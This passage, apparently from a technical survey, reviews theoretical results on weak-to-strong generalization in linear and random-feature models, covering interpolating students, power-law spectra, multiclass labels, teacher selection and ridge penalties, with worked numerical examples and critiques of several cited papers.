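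As before, the copy improves only by learning about the variances from the new inputs. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports a related gain in regression, where the two models differ only in their data and the gain depends on the number of weak labels.

Repeating the process works differently for regression and classification. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses a minimum-norm model that relabels fresh inputs in every round, using real-valued scores as labels. The new weights are the old weights projected onto the space spanned by the new inputs. With c features per label and variance γ in the favored direction, each round multiplies the signal's survival by γ/(γ + c − 1) and divides the variance of the inherited noise by c. Each round also adds new contamination, because the projection scatters part of the signal.

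When the favored direction is suitably strong, the squared error first falls as the noise disappears, then rises as the model forgets the signal. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend stopping after a limited number of rounds. Forgetting harms a classifier less, because only the ratio of survival to contamination matters. Their formulas imply that this ratio approaches a positive limit if γ > 1 + √c, and zero otherwise.

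In the example, with 50,000 fresh inputs per round and scores rather than signs as labels, accuracy rises from 60% to 87% after one round and 96% after two, then barely changes. But the survival shrinks sixfold each round, so the model soon becomes almost useless for regression.

Principal component analysis would also reach this limit. According to the standard formula for spiked data, the first principal component of a single batch of 50,000 inputs lies at an angle of 66 degrees to the true direction and classifies with about 96% accuracy, once the true labels are used to decide which end is positive. The student trained on the signs reaches 84%.

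### Labels that depend on several features

The theorem assumes that the true label depends on a single favored feature. Wu and Sahai argue in an appendix that something close to this assumption is necessary for accuracy to jump from 50% to 100%, even when training on true labels. If the label were the sign of the sum of two equally important favored features, their bound would limit S/C to √2 and the accuracy to about 80%.

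This bound cannot be right. Muthukumar and colleagues had already pointed out that the choice of axes is arbitrary among features of equal variance. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the sum of the two features, the covariance and the minimum-norm solution don't change, and the label depends on one feature again. The appendix's result differs because its formula for contamination leaves out the products between different features, which its definition includes. When the student's output points exactly along the label's direction, those products cancel the supposed contamination.

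A label spread over features of unequal variance does rule out the jump. As long as interpolation still shrinks the signal, each feature contributes to the output in proportion to its variance, so the student overweights some parts of the label and underweights others. If the label is the sign of g₁ + g₂ and the first feature has twice the variance of the second, the student's output tends towards 2g₁ + g₂, and its accuracy tends to 90%, however favorable the other conditions are. If one feature is favored and the other is ordinary, the student learns only the favored one and the limit is 75%.

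A weak teacher can also lose part of the label. Suppose that both features are favored in the student but the teacher has only the first. The weak labels then contain nothing about the second, so the student again cannot exceed 75% accuracy, although it could reach 100% if trained on true labels. The theorem avoids this by assuming a single true feature that is favored in both models.

In real data, the direction that determines the label is rarely a principal direction. Wu and Sahai therefore expect accuracy to move between intermediate levels in practice, and give this as one reason language-model students recover only part of the gap between their teacher and a model trained on true labels. The error in the appendix does not undermine this expectation, because real spectra have many unequal variances. Li and Sonthalia likewise found that, in regression on data with one strong direction,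 the kind of overfitting depends on how well the target aligns with that direction.

### Gaussian features

Gaussian features make the calculation exact because they make the contamination independent of the true feature and allow the axes to be rotated freely. With other distributions, two features can be uncorrelated but still dependent, as a variable and its square are when the variable's distribution is symmetric around zero.

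The Gaussian assumption also explains why accuracy approaches 100% slowly. Many inputs have a true feature close to zero, so a little contamination can flip the prediction. If the true feature always had the same size and only its sign varied, a ratio of 3 would give an accuracy of 99.9% instead of 90%.

Muthukumar and colleagues expect their results for true labels to hold for independent features whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. They say the results do not extend to kernel methods, whose features can depend on one another in complicated ways. For weak labels, Wu and Sahai suggest, but do not prove, that the features need not be independent if every weighted sum of them has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

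### When the student would imitate its teacher

When there are far more weak labels (m) than features (d), the student can no longer fit every label, and gradient descent leads to the ordinary least-squares solution. For Gaussian features, the student's score then tends to √(2/π) times the teacher's, so the two models give the same answers. This is why Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the teacher when m is much larger than d.

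In the two-level model, the student loses its advantage well before that. Once m exceeds d/λ, the true feature's part of the output levels off at √(2/π) ρ, while the contamination from memorized labels keeps growing like √(m/d). The advantage is gone at around ρ²d labels, or u = p + τ_weak, beyond the range the theorem covers. When m is close to d, fitting the labels exactly requires weights so large that the student can be worse than its teacher.

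At a third level of variance, the student can imitate the teacher while still having many more features than labels. Wu and Sahai describe a teacher that relies mostly on a direction with low variance in the teacher's features. If that direction has intermediate variance in the student's features, the student will learn the teacher's mistake from enough weak labels.

The teacher from the first section that was right 70% of the time can illustrate this. Its score mixed the true feature and one irrelevant feature in proportions of 0.73 to 1. Let the student have a million junk features with variance 1, and give the true feature a variance of 1,000 and the irrelevant one a variance of 100. The calculation, with both features' shares of XXᵀ included, gives these accuracies for the student:

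| Weak labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 79% |
| 100,000 | 70% |

The student fits every label exactly in all four rows. At first, the true feature's tenfold advantage in variance more than makes up for its smaller share of the teacher's score. The true feature's contribution to the student's output begins to level off at around 1,000 labels. The irrelevant feature's contribution doesn't begin to level off until around 10,000, and by 100,000 the output has almost exactly the teacher's proportions. If the irrelevant feature had a variance of 1, the student would still be right more than 93% of the time with 10,000 labels. Wu and Sahai likewise expect the range in which the student succeeds to widen as the intermediate variance falls.

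### Many classes and several labels per example

With k classes, each determined by its own favored feature, an ordinary true label marks one class as correct and the rest as incorrect. *Generalization for multiclass classification with overparameterized linear models* (Subramanian et al., 2022) showed how this weakens the signal. Each class is correct for only about one example in k, and only those examples add up along its feature, so survival shrinks by a factor of about k. Contamination also shrinks, because most entries in the class's label vector are close to zero, but only by a factor of √k. The ratio of survival to contamination therefore falls by a factor of √k, apart from logarithms. With k = nᵗ, this gives the earlier condition t < min{1 − r, τ_strong}. *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models* (Wu and Sahai, 2023) analysed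 both sides of this condition.

Labels that mark each example as positive or negative for every class avoid this loss, because each class becomes a two-class problem in which about half the examples are positive. If the labels come from a weak teacher, the ratio for each class is multiplied by ρ instead of divided by √k. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the weak labels do better when k is larger than 1/ρ².

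With 1,000 classes, true labels that mark only the correct class give the student about 13% of the ratio it would have in a two-class problem. The same number of weak labels, from a teacher that is right 60% of the time on each class, gives about 30%, more than twice as much.

The student chooses the class with the highest score. This is harder than getting each sign right, because the highest of many scores may be only slightly above the second highest. But the typical gap shrinks only as 1/√(log k), while the ratio grows as a power of n in the success phase. Wu and Sahai therefore argue that the highest score will usually belong to the correct class.

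Much of the advantage comes from the format of the labels. True labels that marked every class separately would be better than either alternative because they would avoid both the loss of √k and the loss of ρ. The comparison is useful when people can say which class is correct for each example but nobody has recorded how the example relates to the other classes.

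## Regression students that fit every weak label

A regression student must get the size of its outputs right, so the shrinkage that did classifiers little harm is error here. Many explanations of weak-to-strong generalization in regression rely on the student having an advantage over its teacher. For example, Moniri and Hassani show in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) that a student can gain by compensating for a teacher whose penalty on large weights is too small.

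Zeinalpour and Najafi remove these advantages in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their first case, the teacher and student are linear models that use the same d features, and both fit their labels exactly, with no penalty or early stopping. The teacher trains on n true labels with random noise, where n is smaller than d. The student trains on the teacher's real-valued predictions for m new inputs. Error is the average squared difference from the true function on inputs that neither model trained on.

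### The student as a projection of its teacher

Let β be the true weights and β + e the teacher's weights, so that e is the teacher's error. If the matrix X holds the m new inputs, the weak labels are X(β + e). Putting them into the minimum-norm formula gives the student's weights:

Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X(β + e) = P(β + e)

The matrix P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X projects any vector onto the span of the new inputs. The student therefore keeps the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in this m-dimensional space and loses the rest, which has no effect on the weak labels. Once m reaches d, the new inputs span the whole space and the student's weights equal the teacher's.

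The student's weights minus the true weights β equal Pe − (I − P)β. Pe is the part of the teacher's error e inside the span, which the student reproduces, and (I − P)β is the part of β outside the span, which the student misses. These two parts are perpendicular, so the squared length of the difference is the sum of their squared lengths.

Suppose first that every feature has variance 1. The error on new inputs is then the squared length of the difference in weights. The span is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average it contains a fraction m/d of the squared length of any fixed vector. This gives

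expected student error = (1 − m/d)‖β‖² + (m/d)‖e‖²

This is a weighted average of the error of always predicting zero, ‖β‖², and the teacher's error, ‖e‖². The student can beat its teacher only if the teacher is worse than predicting zero, and in that case using no weak labels is best. Because the two parts are perpendicular, the formula holds whether or not the teacher's error is correlated with the truth.

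Zeinalpour and Najafi write that when the features have equal variances, a student without a penalty cannot improve on its teacher. This is slightly too strong, because a teacher that fits noisy labels exactly can do worse than always predicting zero. On average, this happens when the noise variance exceeds (1 − n/d) times the variance of the true function, where n is the number of true labels and d is the number of features. If n is half of d, the noise variance only has to exceed half the variance of the true function.

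### Unequal variances

When the variances differ, the span of the new inputs aligns more with the high-variance directions. Along a direction with variance λᵢ, the student keeps about λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) of the teacher's weight on average, where τ is the number that makes these fractions add up to m. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that the exact fractions also add up to m, lie strictly between 0 and 1, and never increase as the variance falls.

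In this setting, the spectrum follows a power law, λᵢ = i^(−α), where α > 1 is the decay rate. The true weights are random and have the same average size in every direction, so the high-variance directions account for most of the true function.

The simulations use 400 features and 200 true labels. At a decay rate of 1.8, a student with 100 weak labels keeps about 97% of the teacher's weight along the 10th direction, 33% along the 100th and 4% along the last. The first 10 directions account for about 90% of the variance of the true function, but only about 8% of the teacher's error. A filter that kept only those directions would therefore remove most of the error and lose little of the true function.

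The projection filters out the teacher's errors imperfectly, because the weak labels still contain errors along the low-variance directions and the student has to fit those labels exactly. It does so partly by changing its weights on the high-variance directions, which adds new errors there.

The size of this side effect is easiest to see when m is large but still a small fraction of d. Most of the teacher's error then lies along directions about which m labels reveal very little, so it affects the student like random label noise. If the teacher's error is V, the noise has variance V. On power-law data, a minimum-norm interpolator turns label noise of variance V into an error of (α − 1)V on new inputs, which is a case of tempered overfitting. The signal that the student loses becomes negligible as m grows, so

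student's error ≈ (α − 1) × teacher's error

This agrees with the limit Zeinalpour and Najafi derive. The student's error is 20% lower than the teacher's at a decay rate of 1.8, equal to it at 2, and 20% higher at 2.2. Slower decay helps because it leaves more low-variance directions to absorb the memorized errors, as the million junk features did in the first worked example.

### How many weak labels help

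If m is a fixed fraction of d as both grow, the outcome depends on the decay rate:

- **At most 2:** the student beats its teacher at every fraction below 1, however noisy the true labels were.
- **Between 2 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41):** there is one critical fraction. The student beats its teacher above it and does worse below it.
- **Above 2.41:** the same pattern holds if the teacher had few enough true labels compared with d. Otherwise, the student does worse at small fractions, and the analysis leaves open whether it gains at larger ones.

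In the theorem's informal statement, the critical fraction depends partly on the noise level. In the proof, however, the noise level only multiplies the gain, so it cancels out of the condition.

Noise does matter if m stays fixed while d grows, because the signal that the student loses is then no longer negligible. The lost signal is about c × m^(1−α), where c = [(π/α)/sin(π/α)]^α. For a decay rate below 2, the filtering gains about (2 − α)V. With low noise, the student therefore starts to beat its teacher at around

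m = [c / ((2 − α)V)]^(1/(α−1))

A more accurate teacher has a smaller V, so its student needs more weak labels to outperform it. When the decay rate is between 2 and 2.5 and the noise is low enough, no fixed number of weak labels lets the student outperform the teacher. These fixed-m results assume that the error formulas hold outside the range where they have been proved.

Zeinalpour and Najafi checked the formulas with 1,000 simulated runs in each of four settings. The table shows how many weak labels let the student beat its teacher.

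| Decay rate | Noise variance | Formula for 400 features | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 16 or more | 18 or more |
| 1.8 | 2 | any number | any number |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 34 or more | 39 or more |
| 2.2 | 2 | up to 3, or 29 or more | up to 2, or 30 or more |

The upper limit is 399 in every row because the student copies its teacher once it has 400 or more labels. The formula for 400 features is close to the simulations, but the simpler low-noise formula is not. It predicts a threshold of about 31 labels in the first row, almost twice the simulated value.

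In the last row, the noise is so strong that the student succeeds in two separate ranges. The teacher's error is about 4.1, while always predicting zero would give about 1.5. A student with no weak labels would output zero and beat this teacher, and a student with two still beats it. With more labels, the student fits the teacher's noise and amplifies it, until m is a large enough fraction of d for the filtering to outweigh the amplification. Even with 200 weak labels, the student's error is about 3.5, below its teacher's but well above the error from predicting zero.

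The first row describes a more useful teacher, with an error of about 0.91 compared with 1.87 for predicting zero. According to the formulas, the student's error is about 0.70 with 100 weak labels and 0.75 with 200. Someone who knew the noise level could lower the teacher's error to about 0.62 without any new inputs, by multiplying all its outputs by 0.68. The advantage of rescaling disappears as the noise falls, whereas the student's percentage gain does not depend on the noise when d is very large.

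As m approaches d, the student becomes more like its teacher and the gain shrinks to zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi see a parallel in the language-model experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), where too many weak labels also removed the student's advantage.

### A student with more features than its teacher

In the second case, the student is a larger model than its teacher. Each input has d coordinates. The true function depends only on k signal coordinates, which have variance 1. The other d − k background coordinates have a small variance, and their total variance stays fixed as d grows.

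Both models are random-feature models without a nonlinearity, so each feature is a random weighted sum of all d input coordinates. The teacher has width N_T < d, and the student has width N_S and its own independent features. The teacher trains on unlimited, noiseless true labels, so all its error comes from having too few features.

If m and N_S are both larger than d, the student copies its teacher. If either is smaller than k, the student loses part of the signal and does worse. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on a number L, which Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate from the teacher's width:

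- L = k − N_T if N_T < k
- L = (d − k)(N_T − k)/(d − N_T) if N_T > k

The simplest case to derive is a student with unlimited weak labels and a teacher with more than k features. The teacher's weights on the signal coordinates are almost exactly right, but its random features make some weight on the background unavoidable. If the true weights have length 1, the teacher's background weights have squared length T = (d − N_T)/(N_T − k).

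The student's own features make some background weight unavoidable, with a squared length of (d − N_S)/(N_S − k). The student also inherits a fraction (N_S − k)/(d − k) of the teacher's squared length. A narrower student inherits less but has more background weight of its own. The total squared length is smaller than T exactly when k + L < N_S < d.

With a limited number of weak labels, the theorem gives two sets of conditions. If the student has fewer features than weak labels, it beats its teacher when its width is below d and

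N_S > k + L and m > 2N_S(N_S − k)/(N_S − k − L)

Such a student generally cannot fit every label, so it uses ordinary least squares. If it has more features than weak labels, it fits them all and beats its teacher when m lies between the two values

[N_S + 3k − L ± √((N_S + 3k − L)² − 16kN_S)] / 4

In this case m must also be between k and d. If the expression under the root is zero or negative, no number of weak labels below N_S helps.

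The same conditions can be solved for the student's width, with the number of weak labels held fixed. Among widths below m, the student succeeds between k and d if its width also lies between

[m + 2k ± √((m + 2k)² − 8m(k + L))] / 4

Among widths above m, it succeeds only if k < m < d and

m > 2k and N_S > m(2m − 3k + L)/(m − 2k)

One simulation has 400 coordinates, 20 of which carry signal, and a teacher with 16 features, so L = 4. A student with 320 features should beat its teacher when trained on 45 to 143 weak labels, or on 649 or more. Between those ranges it does worse than the teacher, and its error is extremely large near 320 labels, where an exact fit is only just possible. With 200 weak labels, a student should beat the teacher if it has 26 to 94 features, or more than 430.

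In Zeinalpour and Najafi's summary, the scarcer resource, labels or features, determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. That resource has to stay within a limited range, while increasing the other only reduces the random error of the student's fit. In the example, a student of unlimited width succeeds with 40 to 400 weak labels, and a student with unlimited weak labels succeeds with a width of 24 to 400.

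The conditions also imply that the student must have more features than its teacher. This was unnecessary in the first case, where the two models had the same features.

The theorem gives the conditions for a gain but not its size. In the derivation above, the student gains by putting less weight on the background coordinates. The variance of each background coordinate shrinks like 1/d, so this gain tends to zero as d grows. If the teacher has fewer than k features, it also misses a fraction 1 − N_T/k of the true function's variance, or 20% in the example. The student cannot recover this part from the weak labels.

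In 200 simulated runs, the average gain followed the finite-size formula closely except near m = N_S. A second setting, with 80 signal coordinates and a teacher with 64 features, separates the two sets of conditions. For a student with 320 features, the limited range of label counts disappears, but the theorem still predicts a gain with more than about 686 weak labels. This threshold is 731 under the finite-size formula, and the simulated students began to beat their teachers at about 761. With 900 weak labels, the theorem predicts a gain starting at 101 student features, compared with about 118 in both the finite-size formula and the simulations.

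As a negative control, Zeinalpour and Najafi returned to the first setting and fixed either the student's width or the number of weak labels at 10, below the 20 signal coordinates, while varying the other. The student was always worse than its teacher, as predicted. This is an easy test to pass, because such a student can capture only about half of the true function, while the teacher captures about 80%. The failures between the two successful ranges are a harder test of the theory.

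### The best labels for an interpolating student

In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) identify which labels are best for a minimum-norm regression student that fits them all. They compare the student with the same model trained on equally many true labels, not with its teacher.

As before, let rᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) be the fraction of a weight that the student keeps along direction i. Let Ω be the sum of all the rᵢ² divided by m. Suppose the teacher's weight along direction i is g times the true weight βᵢ. Apart from random label noise, this direction contributes to the student's error

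λᵢβᵢ² × [(1 − rᵢg)² + (1 − rᵢ)²g² × Ω/(1 − Ω)]

The first term is the error from shrinkage. A teacher could remove it by exaggerating the true weight, with g = 1/rᵢ. The second term arises because the part of the teacher's function that the student fails to learn acts like label noise. A teacher could remove that by ignoring the direction altogether, with g = 0. The best compromise is

g = rᵢ / [rᵢ² + (1 − rᵢ)² × Ω/(1 − Ω)]

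This is greater than 1 when rᵢ > Ω and less than 1 when rᵢ < Ω. The ideal teacher's weights are therefore larger in magnitude than the true weights in high-variance directions and smaller in low-variance ones. If all the variances are equal, every rᵢ equals Ω and the true weights are best. The true weights are also best when there are more labels than features, because the student then no longer shrinks the teacher's weights.

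A simpler kind of teacher has the true weights on some directions and zero on the rest. If the teacher includes direction i, the student's error from it is (1 − rᵢ)²/(1 − Ω) times that direction's share of the true function's variance. If the teacher leaves it out, the error is the whole share. The student's error is therefore lower when the teacher leaves out every direction for which (1 − rᵢ)² is greater than 1 − Ω, so a teacher with fewer features can provide better training labels than the true function.

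Ildiz and colleagues illustrate this with variances that fall like i^(−2) and a true function whose variance along direction i falls like i^(−1.5). When there are far more features than labels, the ideal teacher exaggerates roughly the first 0.64m directions. The simpler teacher leaves out everything after about the first 0.99m. Without label noise, their formulas give these errors, as a share of the error of a student trained on true labels:

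| Teacher | Teacher's own error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 1.00 |
| Leaves out low-variance directions | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Ideal weights | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Training on either kind of weak label gives a clearly more accurate student than training on true labels, but neither student is more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher leaves out directions, the student can never be more accurate, because it misses everything the teacher misses and adds errors of its own. The result therefore differs from weak-to-strong generalization in the usual sense, where the student outperforms its teacher. These teachers are also built from the true weights, which a real teacher would first have to learn.

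Ildiz and colleagues also tried teachers that learned from data. They trained three small convolutional networks, with about 28,000 to 127,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained network on the small networks' predictions. The large network was more accurate than each of its teachers, but less accurate than when they fine-tuned it on the true labels. They suggest that the small networks did not select features in the way the theory requires. However, the teachers labelled the same images they had trained on, where their predictions were probably more accurate than on new ones. This makes it harder to tell how much the student contributed.

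Even ideal labels do not improve the scaling exponent, the power at which the error falls as the number of labels, m, grows. Suppose the variances fall like i^(−α) and the true function's variance along direction i falls like i^(−b), with both exponents above 1. Ildiz and colleagues show that the student's error falls like m^(−(b−1)) if b < 2α + 1, and like m^(−2α) if b > 2α + 1. These rates hold for both true and ideal labels, provided any label noise shrinks at least as fast as the error.

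In the first case, this is because a student with m labels can only partly learn the directions numbered around m. It loses a roughly constant fraction of the true function in those directions, whatever labels it gets. There are about m such directions, each with variance about m^(−b), so the total loss is about m^(1−b). In the second case, the loss comes mainly from the first few directions. The ideal labels largely undo the shrinkage there, but the noise-like part of the error remains and falls at the same rate.

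In the example, the error falls like 1/√m, so training on the ideal labels gives the same error as training on about 2.6 times as many true labels, however many there are. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reports that a suitable penalty on the weights can change the exponent, but it compares the student's exponent with the teacher's, not with the exponent from training on true labels.

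## Students with different features or stronger penalties

A student can avoid reproducing part of its teacher's error even when it fits every weak label. It can also do so because its own features cannot express the error, or because a penalty on large weights keeps it from fitting the weak labels closely. Many students of these last two kinds do not interpolate, so they also provide a baseline for judging those that do.

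### Shared and unshared directions

In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) study a linear teacher and student whose features span different spaces. The teacher's space has d_T dimensions, the student's has d_S, and the two share d_shared dimensions. The teacher trains on n true labels with noise of variance σ², and the student on m weak labels. Neither uses a penalty, and both have more labels than dimensions. The student therefore uses ordinary least squares and generally cannot fit the weak labels exactly.

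Label noise gives the teacher an average error of σ²/(n − d_T − 1) along each of its directions. Along the shared directions, the student copies this error however many weak labels it has. The rest of the teacher's error is uncorrelated with the student's features, so it acts like random label noise, which least squares reduces by a factor of d_S/m. The errors caused by label noise are therefore

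teacher: σ² × d_T / (n − d_T − 1)

student: σ² × [d_shared + (d_S/m)(d_T − d_shared)] / (n − d_T − 1)

Dong and colleagues measure the student's error on its own training inputs. On new inputs, the factor is slightly larger, d_S/(m − d_S − 1).

Their simulations use d_T = 200 and d_S = 100. With 401 true labels and 1,000 weak ones, the formulas give these errors as multiples of σ²:

| Shared directions | Teacher | Student | Strong model trained on the true labels |
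|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The simulations followed the same pattern. With 10 shared directions and enough weak labels, the student outperformed both its teacher and the strong model trained directly on the true labels. With 90, it outperformed its teacher but not the strong model. When Dong and colleagues reduced the label noise until it no longer dominated the errors from missing features, the student could do worse than its teacher.

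A small overlap between the teacher's and student's features helps only if it contains the true function. Outside the shared directions, the student loses the teacher's signal along with the noise. Dong and colleagues assume that each model's features can express the true function almost completely, and they include the case of no overlap. If the two feature spaces are perpendicular, the variance of the true function cannot exceed the sum of the variances that each model's features fail to express. The student then predicts almost zero, which is accurate only because the true function is also close to zero.

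Their example of a small overlap is recognizing a car's brand from its logo or from its design. Two linear predictors that both closely approximate the same target must be correlated, so the logo and design features would have to share at least one direction. One shared direction can be enough, because a linear target is a single direction.

The simulation with 10 shared directions does not meet this requirement. Its target is spread over 300 directions, and the teacher lacks the 90 most important ones. The shared directions hold only about 2% of the target's variance, so the student could learn at most that much. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 0.0003, while the student in the table has an error of at least 0.0014 at the simulation's noise variance of 0.01. The student beats its teacher mainly by suppressing the teacher's predictions, which were less accurate than always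 predicting zero.

Dong and colleagues also trained linear models to estimate people's ages from photographs. The student used features from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, and the teachers used features from five sizes of ResNet, an older type of image network. When the researchers added noise to the ages in the training data, the students closed more of the gap between their teachers and a strong model trained on true labels. This supports the idea that students gain by reducing the effects of noise.

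The experiment does not test the role of overlap, although Dong and colleagues report larger gains where they measured less of it. The two networks have different coordinate systems, which the researchers matched with a random rotation. The measured overlap therefore averages d_T × d_S divided by the larger network's number of features, whatever the networks have learned. Correlating the two networks' features across photographs would have given a meaningful measurement.

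### Mistakes that the student can express

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) derive a similar result that also covers interpolating students. They split each model's features into a principal part, which the available sample represents well, and a remainder, which can behave like the junk features in the first worked example. When it does, the remainder adds a multiple of the identity to the table of inner products, which has the same effect as a penalty.

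Let K be the table of inner products between the principal features of the m new inputs, divided by m. Let β be the model's penalty and γ the extra penalty from its remaining features. Then define

P = K(K + (β + γ)I)⁻¹

Multiplying a list of labels by a model's matrix P keeps roughly the part that the model's principal features can express. If y is the list of true labels, (I − P_T)y is the part the teacher misses, and P_S(I − P_T)y is the part of this error the student can express. Xue and colleagues prove that the mean square of the entries of P_S(I − P_T)y approaches the mean squared difference, on new inputs, between the student and the same strong model trained on true labels.

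In their example, the truth y is a standard Gaussian and the student has y itself as its principal feature. The teacher has only the mixture √0.6 y + √0.4 ζ, where ζ is independent noise. Its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, which has an error of 0.40, with 0.16 from shrinking y and 0.24 from ζ. The student fits these weak labels almost exactly. Its principal feature captures 0.6y, and its junk features fit the ζ part of the labels with almost no effect on predictions for new inputs, so the student's error is only the 0.16 from shrinking y.

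The remaining error comes entirely from shrinkage. If the task were to predict the sign of y, the teacher would be right about 78% of the time and the student would almost always be right. Unlike Wu and Sahai's student, this one has no feature that contains ζ, so it cannot reproduce the teacher's mistake on new inputs.

Because true labels for the new inputs are usually unavailable, Xue and colleagues use the largest factor by which P_S(I − P_T) can multiply the length of any label vector. They tested whether this number predicts the student's error in three settings, each with one student and many teachers.

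| Student | Teachers | Tasks | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | Output layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Output layer |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model |

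The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings. Among the smaller language models, it predicted that error much better than the teacher's size did.

For Qwen-7B, however, Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations of settings for the measure and reported the best one for each dataset. Choosing the best combination requires knowing the students' actual errors, so this prediction relied on labels. Even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6 on each dataset, so the result does not depend entirely on this choice. The correlations are also with the student's error, not its advantage over its teacher. Better teacher features would tend to lower both models' errors, so the measure could rank students correctly even if none outperformed its teacher.

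### Choosing among several teachers

What a student inherits also matters when several teachers are available. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn linearly from their labels. In the simplest case, the student has unlimited weak labels and learns the function closest to them in a fixed linear space. Its error is

A + (the teacher's error inside the student's space)

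where A is the part of the truth outside that space. The student gains if the teacher's error outside the space is larger than A. With several teachers, Li and Cai use a table of inner products between the inherited errors, which determines the student's error for any weighted average of the teachers' labels.

Teachers with the same average squared error can produce students with different errors. For example, when the teachers' error of 5 consists of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and A = 2, the student's error is 3 if it cannot represent the direction with the larger error, and 6 if that is the only one of the two it can represent. Li and Cai prove that even complete knowledge of the teachers' own errors, including how they correlate, is generally not enough to determine the student's error.

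Weighting teachers by accuracy can therefore make the student inherit much more error than necessary. Suppose one teacher has an error of 10, of which the student inherits only 0.01, and another has an error of 1, all of which the student inherits. If the errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate weighted average gives the first teacher a weight of only 9%, and the student inherits an error of 0.83. Giving that teacher a weight of 99% would reduce the inherited error to 0.01. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between the inherited errors under the two weightings has no upper limit.

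Unlabelled data cannot always determine the choice. In one of their examples, u, z and v are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can represent u and z but not v. One teacher predicts 2u + z + v and another predicts −2u + z − v, while the truth is either u/2 + v or its negative. The unlabelled evidence is the same in both cases. But when the student learns from the first teacher, its error is 1 higher than the teacher's if the truth is u/2 + v and 3 lower if the truth is the negative. The best weights on the first and second teachers are 5/8 and 3/8 in the first case, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the second.

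True labels can resolve this uncertainty. According to Li and Cai, the number needed depends on the directions that the other evidence leaves unresolved, not on the student's total number of features. Knowing how the teachers were trained also helps, because then the only unknown part of the truth is the part that none of them can detect. The measure of Xue and colleagues also relies on knowledge of the models, using only their features and penalties and not the teachers' predictions.

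These results require the student to learn linearly, with settings that do not depend on the labels. Fine-tuning a whole network breaks that assumption.

### Correcting a teacher's penalty

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani consider a teacher and student with the same d features, all of equal variance. Both use ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared training error plus a penalty λ times the sum of squared weights. The true function has variance 1, and the teacher's best penalty is σ²d/n.

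If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, no ridge student of this kind can outperform it. A teacher with the best penalty already makes the best possible use of the true labels, because the true weights in this model are drawn from a Gaussian with no preferred direction. Its student has no other information about those weights. For random features, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* similarly reports that students of optimally tuned teachers have no better scaling exponent than their teachers.

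If the teacher's penalty is too small, its weights contain too much noise, and a student with its own penalty can shrink them. Take 500 features, 2,000 true labels with noise variance 2, and a teacher without a penalty. The formulas give these errors, compared with 1 for always predicting zero:

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Teacher without a penalty | 0.67 |
| Student with 400 weak labels, no penalty | 0.73 |
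| Student with 400 weak labels, best penalty | 0.61 |
| Student with 2,000 weak labels, best penalty | 0.43 |
| Teacher's outputs multiplied by 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Teacher with the best penalty | 0.37 |

With 2,000 weak labels, any sufficiently small positive penalty lets the student outperform its teacher. With 400, there are fewer labels than features, and the student outperforms its teacher only when the penalty is between about 0.04 and 1.7.

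The teacher also has to be bad enough for an overparameterized student to gain. The condition printed in the paper does not follow from its own error formula. For a teacher without a penalty and with more true labels than features, that formula requires the teacher's error to exceed

(1 + s)/(3 − s), where s = √(1 − m/d)

which is 0.57 in the example. The closer m is to zero, the closer this threshold gets to 1, the error of always predicting zero.

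None of these students does better than a rescaled teacher. When all the variances are equal, a ridge student shrinks every direction by the same factor on average, but its random sample of inputs makes the shrinkage uneven and adds error.

A student can beat even the best-penalized teacher if its penalty is better suited to the task. Moniri and Hassani model this with a student that hardly penalizes weights along one chosen direction, which it might have learned in pretraining. The student improves because this direction carries information about the truth that was in neither set of labels. If the correlation between the direction and the true weights is ζ, the student's error falls by ζ² times a nonnegative amount. With 2,000 weak labels and ζ = 0.8, the student's best error in the example is about 0.32, compared with 0.37 for the best teacher. With a perfectly aligned direction, the student's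 best error would be 0.14.

### Does lost information hurt?

The student with 400 weak labels and no penalty does worse than its teacher. Moniri and Hassani explain that an overparameterized student loses some of the teacher's information and needs a stronger penalty to compensate. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi agree that information is lost but argue that the effect depends on which directions the lost information comes from.

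The two sides describe different data. In the equal-variance example, the student loses a fifth of the teacher's labels in every direction. This removes 0.13 of the teacher's error but also 0.20 of the true function, so the student's error is 0.07 higher than the teacher's. With the power-law variances from the previous section, the losses fell mostly on directions with much error and little signal, so 100 weak labels reduced the error from 0.91 to 0.70 without any penalty.

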